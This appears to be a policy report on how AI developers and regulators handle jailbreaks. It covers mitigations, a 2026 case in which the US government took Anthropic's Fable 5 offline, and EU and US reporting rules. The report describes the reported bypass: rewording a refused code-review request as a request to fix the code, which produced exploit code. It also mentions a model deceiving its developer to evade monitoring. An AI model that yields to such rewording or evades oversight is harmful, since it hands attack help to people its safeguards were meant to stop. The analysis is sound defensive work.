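Developers can put this reasoning into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The writer breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that people can test. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) sketches such an argument for a model whose safeguards should keep the added risk of a large-scale harm below some threshold.

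Their example gives the developer one month to respond if the risk starts to rise. They call the month "an arbitrary stand-in" for a developer's cautious estimate of how long it would need to notice the problem and reduce the risk before it crosses the threshold. It isn't a recommended deadline, and a developer with evidence that it can respond faster could use a shorter time.

The invented example shows why that number matters. Suppose the developer's threshold is 0.1 expected incidents per jailbreak. At 0.02 expected incidents a day, a jailbreak would reach the threshold in five days, so a two-day response would stay below it and a thirty-day response would exceed it. A developer that needed a month to respond would have to reduce the daily figure to about 0.003, one-sixth of its level in the example, to make the same safety claim.

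Response time also has to include the time it takes to notice the jailbreak. If a criminal group uses a jailbreak privately for 28 days and the developer patches it two days after finding out, people are exposed for 30 days. The two-day patch time covers only the shorter and easier part of that period. A safety case would need evidence of how quickly the developer both detects and patches jailbreaks, for example from staged attacks that its monitoring staff don't know are coming.

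Outsiders can't do this calculation for the leading models. OpenAI based its decision to release GPT-5.6 partly on an internal safeguards report and published a summary that omits details attackers could use. Some of that secrecy is necessary, but a developer could publish its median time from first use of a jailbreak to a verified fix without helping attackers much.

Clymer and colleagues also count any change to the model's deployment that reduces the risk in time, not only a patch. The developer can make some of these changes while engineers are still figuring out how the jailbreak works.

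### Handing risky requests to a weaker model

A developer can let a weaker model answer requests that its classifiers flag, as Anthropic did automatically for Fable 5 and OpenAI does when a user chooses to retry. An attacker then gets less capable help, and an honest user still gets an answer. But this only works when a classifier flags the request, so a universal jailbreak that fools the classifier will still reach the strongest model.

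To contain a jailbreak that it hasn't yet patched, a developer would have to send requests to a weaker model based on their topic. OpenAI already has a classifier that detects whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity or biology, before another system decides whether it is harmful. OpenAI could use that classifier to send all cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. An attacker can hide a harmful purpose more easily than the whole subject, although a good enough disguise might hide both. Everyone who does legitimate security work would lose access to the better model until the patch was ready.

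The weaker model also has to be weak enough to limit the harm from a jailbreak. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biology, and Luna, the smallest, lacks the activation classifiers that protect the other two. Moving an attacker from Sol to Luna would give them worse help, but it might also make the jailbreak easier. An older model with well-tested safeguards could be a safer choice than the cheapest current one.

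### Stricter rules for suspect accounts

OpenAI can also act on a user's whole account instead of a single prompt. It may monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for vetted access, remove the most sensitive capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. For high-risk accounts, Astra has a stricter refusal setting that turns down most of the dual-use hacking requests allowed for ordinary users. OpenAI's monitoring also considers more context for these accounts, which should help against attacks spread over several conversations.

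These measures can work without anyone understanding the jailbreak, since the developer only has to recognise suspicious behaviour. But attackers are rare, so even an accurate system will mostly restrict honest users. In another invented example, 100 of a million accounts belong to attackers. A system that identifies 80% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would restrict 80 attackers and about 1,000 honest users, so more than nine in ten of the restricted accounts would belong to honest users.

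That is a good reason to start with stricter refusals and save bans for stronger evidence, because a mistaken refusal harms an honest user much less than a mistaken ban. Security professionals would still be heavily affected, because they often test exploits all day and so look much like attackers. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" for this reason and directs such users to its vetted programmes.

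Restrictions can also affect innocent users. When a business builds a product on a model, thousands of its customers may reach the model through the business's single account, so banning that account would cut them all off because of one attacker. OpenAI lets businesses attach an identifier to each end user's traffic so that OpenAI can restrict only the person responsible. But the identifier is optional, and an attacker who loses one account can try to open another.

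### Identity checks

Identity checks let a developer block much more for the general public without taking the same tools away from defenders. In OpenAI's results for Astra, the model with standard access completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that demonstrates a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. In tasks that simulated authorised attacks on a system, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

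Vetted users still face limits. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of arbitrary hacking tasks, and monitoring continues. Individuals must also turn on extra account security, and OpenAI restricts access for organisations and countries it considers high-risk.

These checks don't remove the danger of a jailbreak on an ordinary account, because the same model can write the exploits for both groups and the safeguards determine who gets them. Someone who jailbreaks the standard version is trying to get from 2.4% to 92% without identifying themselves. The checks help indirectly. Once vetted defenders have their own route, the developer can widen the safety margin for everyone else with less disruption to legitimate work.

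A vetted user's stolen account is also far more valuable than an ordinary one, and OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities among the threats to Astra. Vetting is most likely to exclude independent researchers, small charities and defenders in restricted countries, who may have legitimate work but little documentation to prove it. Developers can exclude fewer of them by accepting several kinds of evidence, though each additional kind gives impostors another way to try.

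### Releasing in stages and withdrawing a model

A developer can limit the number of potential attackers by giving a model to a small group first. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*. OpenAI released the model to everyone else 13 days after announcing the preview.

Thirteen days is enough time for several of the classifier patches Anthropic describes, but not for a major redesign. A preview also gives limited evidence about jailbreaks, because vetted partners have little reason to attack the model and a lot to lose if they do. The preview is most useful when the developer has specialists attack the safeguards at the same time, as OpenAI did. Defenders outside the preview group have to wait, including those whose systems attackers may already be probing with other models.

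If a jailbreak is severe and no other measure contains it, the developer can withdraw the model. This stops everyone from using the jailbreak on that model, including attackers the developer hasn't identified. It also takes the model away from every legitimate user, as happened with Fable 5 in June.

The exposure formula can help a developer decide whether to withdraw the model. In the invented example, each day online adds 0.02 expected incidents. If a day offline would cost users and the developer $20 million, withdrawal is worthwhile when an average incident would do more than $1 billion of damage ($20 million ÷ 0.02). A major attack on a banking system could exceed that, while the theft of one company's files probably wouldn't. The calculation leaves out lost lives and the model's benefits to defenders, and the developer would have to estimate the 0.02 under severe time pressure. The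 developer would also lose revenue by withdrawing the model, which gives it a reason to underestimate the danger.

A developer could withdraw only part of a service. It could switch off tool use, so that the model could discuss hacking but not carry it out, or close the API while leaving the chat service open. These measures make sense if the jailbreak depends on the removed feature, but they mostly inconvenience customers if attackers can easily do the missing steps with other software.

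### Warning likely targets

All of these measures are meant to stop the attacker from getting help. A developer can also warn potential targets, which makes the help less likely to lead to harm. For example, the developer might find in its logs that several people used a jailbreak to look for flaws in the same program. If it warned the program's maker, the maker could repair the flaws even if the jailbreak still worked.

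OpenAI has done something similar with flaws found in its own tests. When Astra discovered previously unknown weaknesses in a browser and an operating system, OpenAI had the model write reports and patches and sent the findings to the software's maintainers. It withheld the product names so that attackers couldn't use the information before the flaws were fixed. It also shares threat intelligence with some business customers whose products handle a lot of security work. Developers could issue warnings after a jailbreak in the same way.

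The main difficulty is deciding whom to warn and how often. If a jailbreak can help with attacks on thousands of kinds of software, a general warning gives defenders little to act on, and frequent false alarms would teach them to ignore the real ones. A specific warning is more useful, but it may reveal what a customer asked the model, and it might be wrong if that customer was a legitimate tester. Repairs also take time, so attackers may still act before they are finished.

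Warnings are harder to use in biology, where the potential victims may be the whole population. A developer could alert public health agencies or companies that make DNA to order, which might notice a suspicious purchase, but this would help only if the attacker needed their services. Nor could a warning let people fix their vulnerability to a disease the way a company fixes its software.

### Why open-weight models are different

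Everything except the warnings relies on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine the model's behaviour. Anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run a private copy.

Anyone who has downloaded a model can run it without the classifiers, which are separate programs. The developer sees no prompts, so it has no logs to search and no account to restrict. It also can't send a request to a weaker model or ask for identification. It can release a patched version or remove the original from its website, but people who have already downloaded the original can keep using and sharing it, so the number of days until the jailbreak is fixed has no upper limit in the exposure formula.

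The only protection that comes with the weights is what the developer trained into the model. Anyone who has the weights can change that too by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a relatively small set of examples. Someone who can remove the model's refusals this way doesn't need a universal jailbreak.

Developers could instead remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the data for open-weight protein models, which are specialised biological tools, reduced the targeted abilities without doing much damage to others, but that the protection didn't necessarily survive fine-tuning. An attacker who has the missing data may be able to teach it to the model. Filtering is still worth doing because this takes more work than using a model that already has the knowledge.

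Open-weight models also limit how long a patch to a closed model remains useful. In July, AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, open models will match GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability between November 2026 and February 2027, and Astra's between January and April 2027. These dates are extrapolated from only a handful of models, and the gap could widen if developers of open models fall behind or decide to keep their best work private.

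Until an open model catches up, patching a closed model can keep attackers from using the strongest hacking abilities while defenders use them to find and repair software flaws. Once one does, attackers can get the same help without a jailbreak, and patching the closed model again won't take it away. Software repairs made in the meantime will still provide protection.

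## What happened when the US government acted on a reported jailbreak?

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, and the public evidence mostly supports that description, so this wasn't a universal jailbreak. The case matters because the government had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. Officials acted within about a day, while they and Anthropic still disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was.

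### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June, along with Mythos 5, the less restricted version for trusted partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that nobody had objected. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that told agencies to set up voluntary testing of powerful models before release. Officials had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case, according to several sources in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

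Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing the model. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, a Politico article, give a different account, in which the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

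At least five other companies also called officials. FOX Business reported that they and Amazon had found a workaround that opened up the model's full hacking abilities. That claim is much broader than anything in the public descriptions of Amazon's report.

According to Axios's source at Anthropic, at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to officials on three calls and argued that the reported jailbreak was a specific bypass, less dangerous than one that removes all the safeguards. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which Bloomberg obtained and NewsTimes (2026) quoted in part. The letter required Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any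 'foreign person' wherever located". Violations could lead to civil and criminal penalties.

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it. The order therefore covered foreign users living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. A script that Willison (2026) used to message Fable 5 every minute got its first error at 9:59 p.m.

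The order was written as a restriction on foreigners but had the effect of a recall, and officials seem to have intended this. When Amodei called Lutnick that night to say that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### What Amazon's researchers did

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, gives the most detailed public description of it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to fix the code. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn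 the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, since defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. Anthropic also calls it routine defence, but adds that in one case Fable 5 produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The two descriptions may well refer to the same code. A script that checks a repair usually has to trigger the original flaw, and an attacker can use the same script on unrepaired software.

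Moussouris's claim that the researchers bypassed no safeguards is too strong, because Fable 5 refused their first request and then gave much the same help when they reworded it. Anthropic's description of this as a minor jailbreak that reached only the safety margin is more convincing. Asking a model to fix code helps only someone who already has the code, and it offers no obvious way to get ransomware or help breaking into a network.

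Anthropic's tests, in which weaker models reproduced Amazon's results, also support this view. They are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique, because easy flaws can't show what Fable 5 would find if someone used the same prompt on harder code. Officials most needed to know what it would find there, but neither Amazon's report, as Moussouris describes it, nor Anthropic's comparison included that information.

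Moussouris isn't entirely detached from the dispute. Anthropic chose her to read the report, though she says the company isn't paying her, and she sits on an advisory committee at the Commerce Department. CyberScoop reported that she and dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable". The letter shows that many professionals thought the restrictions would hurt defenders. But Moussouris says the other signers hadn't read Amazon's report, so the letter isn't independent evidence of what the jailbreak could do.

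### Why the administration says it acted

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public defence of the order. Tom's Hardware summarises it in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak in the safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos. He said officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls when he refused. Sacks rejected Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak wasn't serious, arguing that any bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious.

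Anthropic had made this argument easier by saying repeatedly that models of the Mythos class were too good at hacking for public release, and by relying on safeguards to make Fable 5 different. If Amazon could get past those safeguards within two days, officials had reason to wonder what else the safeguards would fail to stop. An administration official also told Axios that other models weren't a comparable threat because they didn't reach Mythos's level. On this view, it didn't matter much that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, because a fully jailbroken Fable 5 would be more dangerous than a fully jailbroken GPT-5.5.

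The National Security Agency (NSA) also advised the administration. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (Wired, 2026) reported that the agency reviewed the problem and believed Fable 5's guardrails could be removed. A White House official told Politico that they felt they had "proof". The government had much better grounds than the public evidence suggests if the NSA had extended Amazon's technique to harder and more harmful tasks, but the agency's finding added little to Amazon's if it had only confirmed that the technique worked.

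In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before Congress. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler said assessing models was the job of CAISI, which is also part of the department. He also confirmed the letter had gone out without an interagency review, which he said the rules didn't require. Only about a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter, so any evaluation must have been quick.

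### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

Officials emphasized Anthropic's attitude as much as the jailbreak. A senior official told FOX Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened". Sources close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything.

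The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If Amazon had told Anthropic about its finding, as Herrera and Nolan report, Anthropic probably knew about the jailbreak before the government called, though it may not have realized that officials were calling about that one. Anthropic then kept the model online while arguing that the finding was minor. Officials could reasonably see this as a refusal to act, while Anthropic could see it as a disagreement that more discussion would settle.

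Even a quick classifier patch would probably have taken longer than the government's 90-minute deadline, so Anthropic could have met it only by withdrawing the model. The source who spoke to Axios suggested that withdrawing it temporarily, while Anthropic investigated, would have been enough.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked it to. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected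 that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, though Anthropic said officials didn't raise this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

These concerns would help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5's trusted users already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 gave them little. A better classifier for Fable 5 wouldn't have kept the wrong people from getting access to Mythos 5.

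Politics may also have motivated the order. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were the reason for the order, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic. The public evidence doesn't show how much weight officials gave to each reason.

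### How Fable 5 came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, 14 June, but the first talks ended two days later without a deal. A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to show that it had already resolved the problem. CAISI and the NSA disagreed and asked for further fixes.

A company sued the government over the order on 23 June. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the order's legal basis plausible but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more sceptical.

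On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved US organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. In his letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. Officials could check who was on the Mythos 5 list of just over 100 companies and agencies, while Fable 5 needed safeguards that would hold against anyone.

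Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that what occasionally gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and the system sends those to the older Opus 4.8.

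Anthropic's own tests suggest that this patch does little to hinder someone who repeats Amazon's experiment. Opus 4.8 was among the models that could find the same flaws, so a blocked user might get the same answer from that older model. The patch is more useful against an attacker who wants to use the technique on harder code, where Fable 5's greater ability matters. But a programmer with an equally hard bug to fix may also have to use the weaker model.

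Moussouris predicted in June that removing this capability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. The extra blocks suggest that she was right about this trade-off. But she had also called the behaviour impossible to fix in any meaningful way, and Anthropic did block it. In July, she complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while the bugs remain for attackers to find. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of additional false positives, so readers can't weigh them against what the patch prevented.

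According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Their praise for the old safeguards is awkward for the government, which had forced the model offline because it didn't trust those safeguards. The praise doesn't necessarily contradict CAISI's rejection of the first fixes, since strong safeguards can still have a gap that needs closing. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's judgement, and Anthropic had good reason to present it favourably.

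Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The article said it wasn't immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Other developers therefore learned that the government could take a model offline, but not what standard their safeguards would have to meet.

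### What Anthropic promised

When the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- It will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. They will also get the safeguards, and Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share the new safeguards for independent testing. Officials will also see its threat intelligence reports before publication.
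- It will set up dedicated teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic also began drafting a common severity scale with other companies and announced a team to watch its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports.

Early access mostly extends what Anthropic was already doing. The company had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and the US government had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch. More testing might have found Amazon's technique earlier, but it wouldn't have settled whether the technique was dangerous.

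The promise to share information more directly addresses what went wrong in June, when the government heard about the jailbreak from Amazon's chief executive. If Anthropic had sent CAISI the finding with its own analysis as soon as Amazon reported it, officials could have started with a technical assessment. But the promise covers only "significant" jailbreaks, and Anthropic didn't think this one was significant. Unless the government helps define "significant", Anthropic could keep the promise and officials could still hear about the next disputed jailbreak from someone else.

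### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and the preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

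The request had other causes besides the Fable 5 case. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the shutdown, and a source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The June executive order had already called for voluntary testing. But the shutdown must have made the request harder to refuse, since OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best models in a single day.

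The administration's descriptions of the process are hard to reconcile. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official disputed that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for release, saying "no such permission is required or granted". In June, however, another official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. A company can legally decline to follow it, but it would be taking a large risk.

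A staged release was much less disruptive than a recall. OpenAI's customers had to wait 13 days for a model they hadn't used yet, while Anthropic's customers had almost no notice before losing one they had started to rely on.

### Deciding before the facts are clear

On 12 June, officials couldn't be sure whether the jailbreak was narrow, and waiting to find out was risky. Suppose, as an invented example, that each day offline costs users and the developer $20 million, and that a broad jailbreak would cause an average of $500 million of damage for each day the model stays online. If a narrow jailbreak causes no damage, a shutdown is worthwhile when the chance that the jailbreak is broad exceeds 4% ($20 million ÷ $500 million). Officials who had just heard from the NSA that the guardrails could be removed might easily have put the chance above 4%.

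By the same calculation, it is better to bring the model back once tests push the chance below 4%. This makes a shutdown of a day or two much easier to defend than one of more than two weeks. Testers already had the technique, so they could have tried it on a range of forbidden tasks, such as writing ransomware, breaking into a test network and exploiting a difficult flaw. If it failed on nearly all of them, it was narrow. Anthropic already had such tasks from its pre-launch tests.

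Officials also had less drastic options. CNAS recommends that the government match its response to the assessed risk. Responses would range from patching the jailbreak, to broader safeguard changes and identity checks, to cutting off public access. Anthropic could have sent all requests to review or repair code to Opus 4.8 while the testing went on. Programmers would have had a weaker model for a few days, and everyone else could have kept using Fable 5. The order ruled this out because it was based on nationality, and Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign.

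Some of the harm outlasted the order. An article in Lawfare argues that it damaged the trust of AI users around the world in a way that will be hard to repair. A Japanese lab advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the US defence contractor Palantir encouraged customers to consider open-weight models. Competitors' advertising is poor evidence of how many customers left. But developers of open-weight models can't patch every copy or monitor for misuse, so if customers switched to these models because of the order, a recall meant to reduce the danger from jailbreaks could increase it elsewhere.

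### If the jailbreak had been universal

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, which it couldn't have said about a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given much of that ability to anyone who had the method. A classifier trained to recognise one way of asking for code repairs might not have stopped it.

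Anthropic would probably also have objected less to a shutdown. It says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair legal process grounded in technical facts. Anthropic might still have criticised the procedure, because the June letter gave no specific details of the danger, but it would have been much harder to argue that the model should stay online.

The government's handling of GPT-5.6 makes it less certain that a universal jailbreak would have led to a tougher response. OpenAI released that model eight days after Fable 5 returned, and the US government didn't stop the release, although the British AI Security Institute still expected to find universal jailbreaks in the model. There were good reasons to treat the two cases differently, since the institute had inside access and reported its jailbreaks privately before the launch. Still, only Fable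 5 went offline, even though its jailbreak was narrow and those in GPT-5.6 were universal. This suggests that the timing of a report and the developer's relationship with officials can matter as much as the severity of the jailbreak.

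## What can regulators require or order when a jailbreak is found?

In June, US officials responded to a jailbreak with an export rule because they had no rule written for jailbreaks. Suppose someone now confirms a universal jailbreak in a model already on sale, and nobody has traced any harm to it yet. This is the best time to act, because a patch or a restriction can still come before an attack. But most current reporting duties begin only after serious harm. The EU's rules probably require the developer to tell a regulator about the jailbreak, but no other regime's rules do, and no regime sets a deadline for fixing it.

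| | Must the developer report the jailbreak? | Is there a deadline for a fix? | Can an authority restrict or withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably, by updating its risk report | No, only a general duty to reduce the risk | Yes |
| California (SB 53) | No | No | No |
| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | No | No | No |
| US export controls | No | No | Yes, by requiring a licence for foreign users |
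| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | No | No | No |
| UK | No, testing is voluntary | No | The AI Security Institute can't |

### The EU

*Article 55* of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks (large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities) and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out specific steps for meeting these duties. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, as Christoph notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Meta hasn't, and the Commission has said that developers outside the code can expect more requests for information.

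The code sets a deadline for each kind of serious incident, counted from the day the developer learns of its model's involvement:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights.

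A developer must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model contributed to harm. In the test case there is no harm, so none of these deadlines applies. If an attack followed, the developer would have to explain how someone got past the safeguards, and the AI Office might not learn of the jailbreak until then.

The Office could learn of the jailbreak sooner through another part of the code. Each developer that signs the code gives the Office a Model Report, in which it argues that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this argument. The code's examples include near misses and developments suggesting that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate. A universal jailbreak seems to qualify, especially if the original report relied on testers'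 failure to find one. The developer would then have to repeat its full risk assessment, and add safeguards if the risk was no longer acceptable.

This could still be slow. The developer has to complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time", and only after confirming it do the five business days for sending the Office an updated report begin. If the new assessment took six weeks, the Office might not see it until the seventh week.

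A developer's warnings could also weaken this duty. If the developer had told the Office before launch that people would probably find universal jailbreaks, and had relied on monitoring and quick patches to keep the risk acceptable, it could argue that the discovery didn't undermine that reasoning. The argument would be fair if the jailbreak had taken months to find and the monitoring had caught it, but weak if a tester had found it in an afternoon. The code already requires an update when certain conditions listed in the developer's report are met, so the Office could press developers to include a specific one, such as an outsider finding a universal jailbreak in less than a week.

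The Commission can also act without a report. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. This summer's amendments to the act postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change these powers. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission has less power to act on a jailbreak that works only on an older model.

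The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, lets the Commission ask a developer to add safeguards if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". It can make either request even if nobody has been harmed. Only a request for safeguards explicitly requires an evaluation, so the Commission could arguably ask for a withdrawal before an evaluation, though the developer would probably dispute whether that was necessary.

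The Commission will probably begin with technical discussions with the developer, which the AI Office has described as its preferred first step, rather than order a withdrawal. If, during a formal dialogue, the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. This could work well for jailbreaks, because the developer knows best which repair is possible and the binding promise could include a deadline.

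But the Office may be too small to do any of this quickly. Christoph says its unit for the most capable models is small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators is even smaller. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year. Opening cases within months is fast for a regulator, but a developer may patch a jailbreak in days.

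### California and New York

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to the model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
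- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Before a model has hurt anyone, only deception by the model can count as a reportable incident. In a jailbreak, it is usually the user who deceives the model or its classifiers. If a user gets a model to answer in code words that a classifier can't recognize, though, the model is arguably using a deceptive technique against its developer's monitoring. Still, the clause reads as if legislators had in mind a model that turns against its developer, so a developer could reasonably conclude that it didn't have to report this kind of jailbreak.

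California also has a 24-hour rule for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It doesn't apply in the test case because the jailbreak alone isn't a critical safety incident.

Legislators narrowed the law to answer its opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists the changes. One limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm". Others dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

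Even serious harm may not make an incident reportable, because a catastrophic risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. If the incident is a cyberattack, the model must also have acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who used a universal jailbreak to write exploits and then directed the attack personally might therefore cause billions of dollars of damage without creating a reportable incident. The law sets no such condition for biological or chemical weapons, so expert-level help with one can count even when a person does all the remaining work.

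California's law is stricter than Anthropic's severity scale in one respect. Anthropic gives a jailbreak a lower score if other AI models already offer the same capability. The law disregards risks from publicly accessible information, but only if the information comes from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer couldn't dismiss the risk from a jailbreak by showing that a competitor's model gives out the same information.

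Some of SB 53's other duties apply before any harm occurs. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that promised there to patch severe jailbreaks within ten days would have to do so. No developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a company could violate this rule by continuing to claim that nobody had broken its safeguards. The law also protects certain safety employees who warn the authorities that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection could cover an employee who saw managers ignore a universal jailbreak, but not an outside contractor who found it.

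These duties are useful, but a developer can avoid a deadline by not including one in its framework, and the law doesn't require developers to announce a jailbreak. The penalty is also small for the largest companies. In the earlier invented example, where a day offline cost users and the developer $20 million, the maximum fine of $1 million would equal the cost of about 72 minutes offline.

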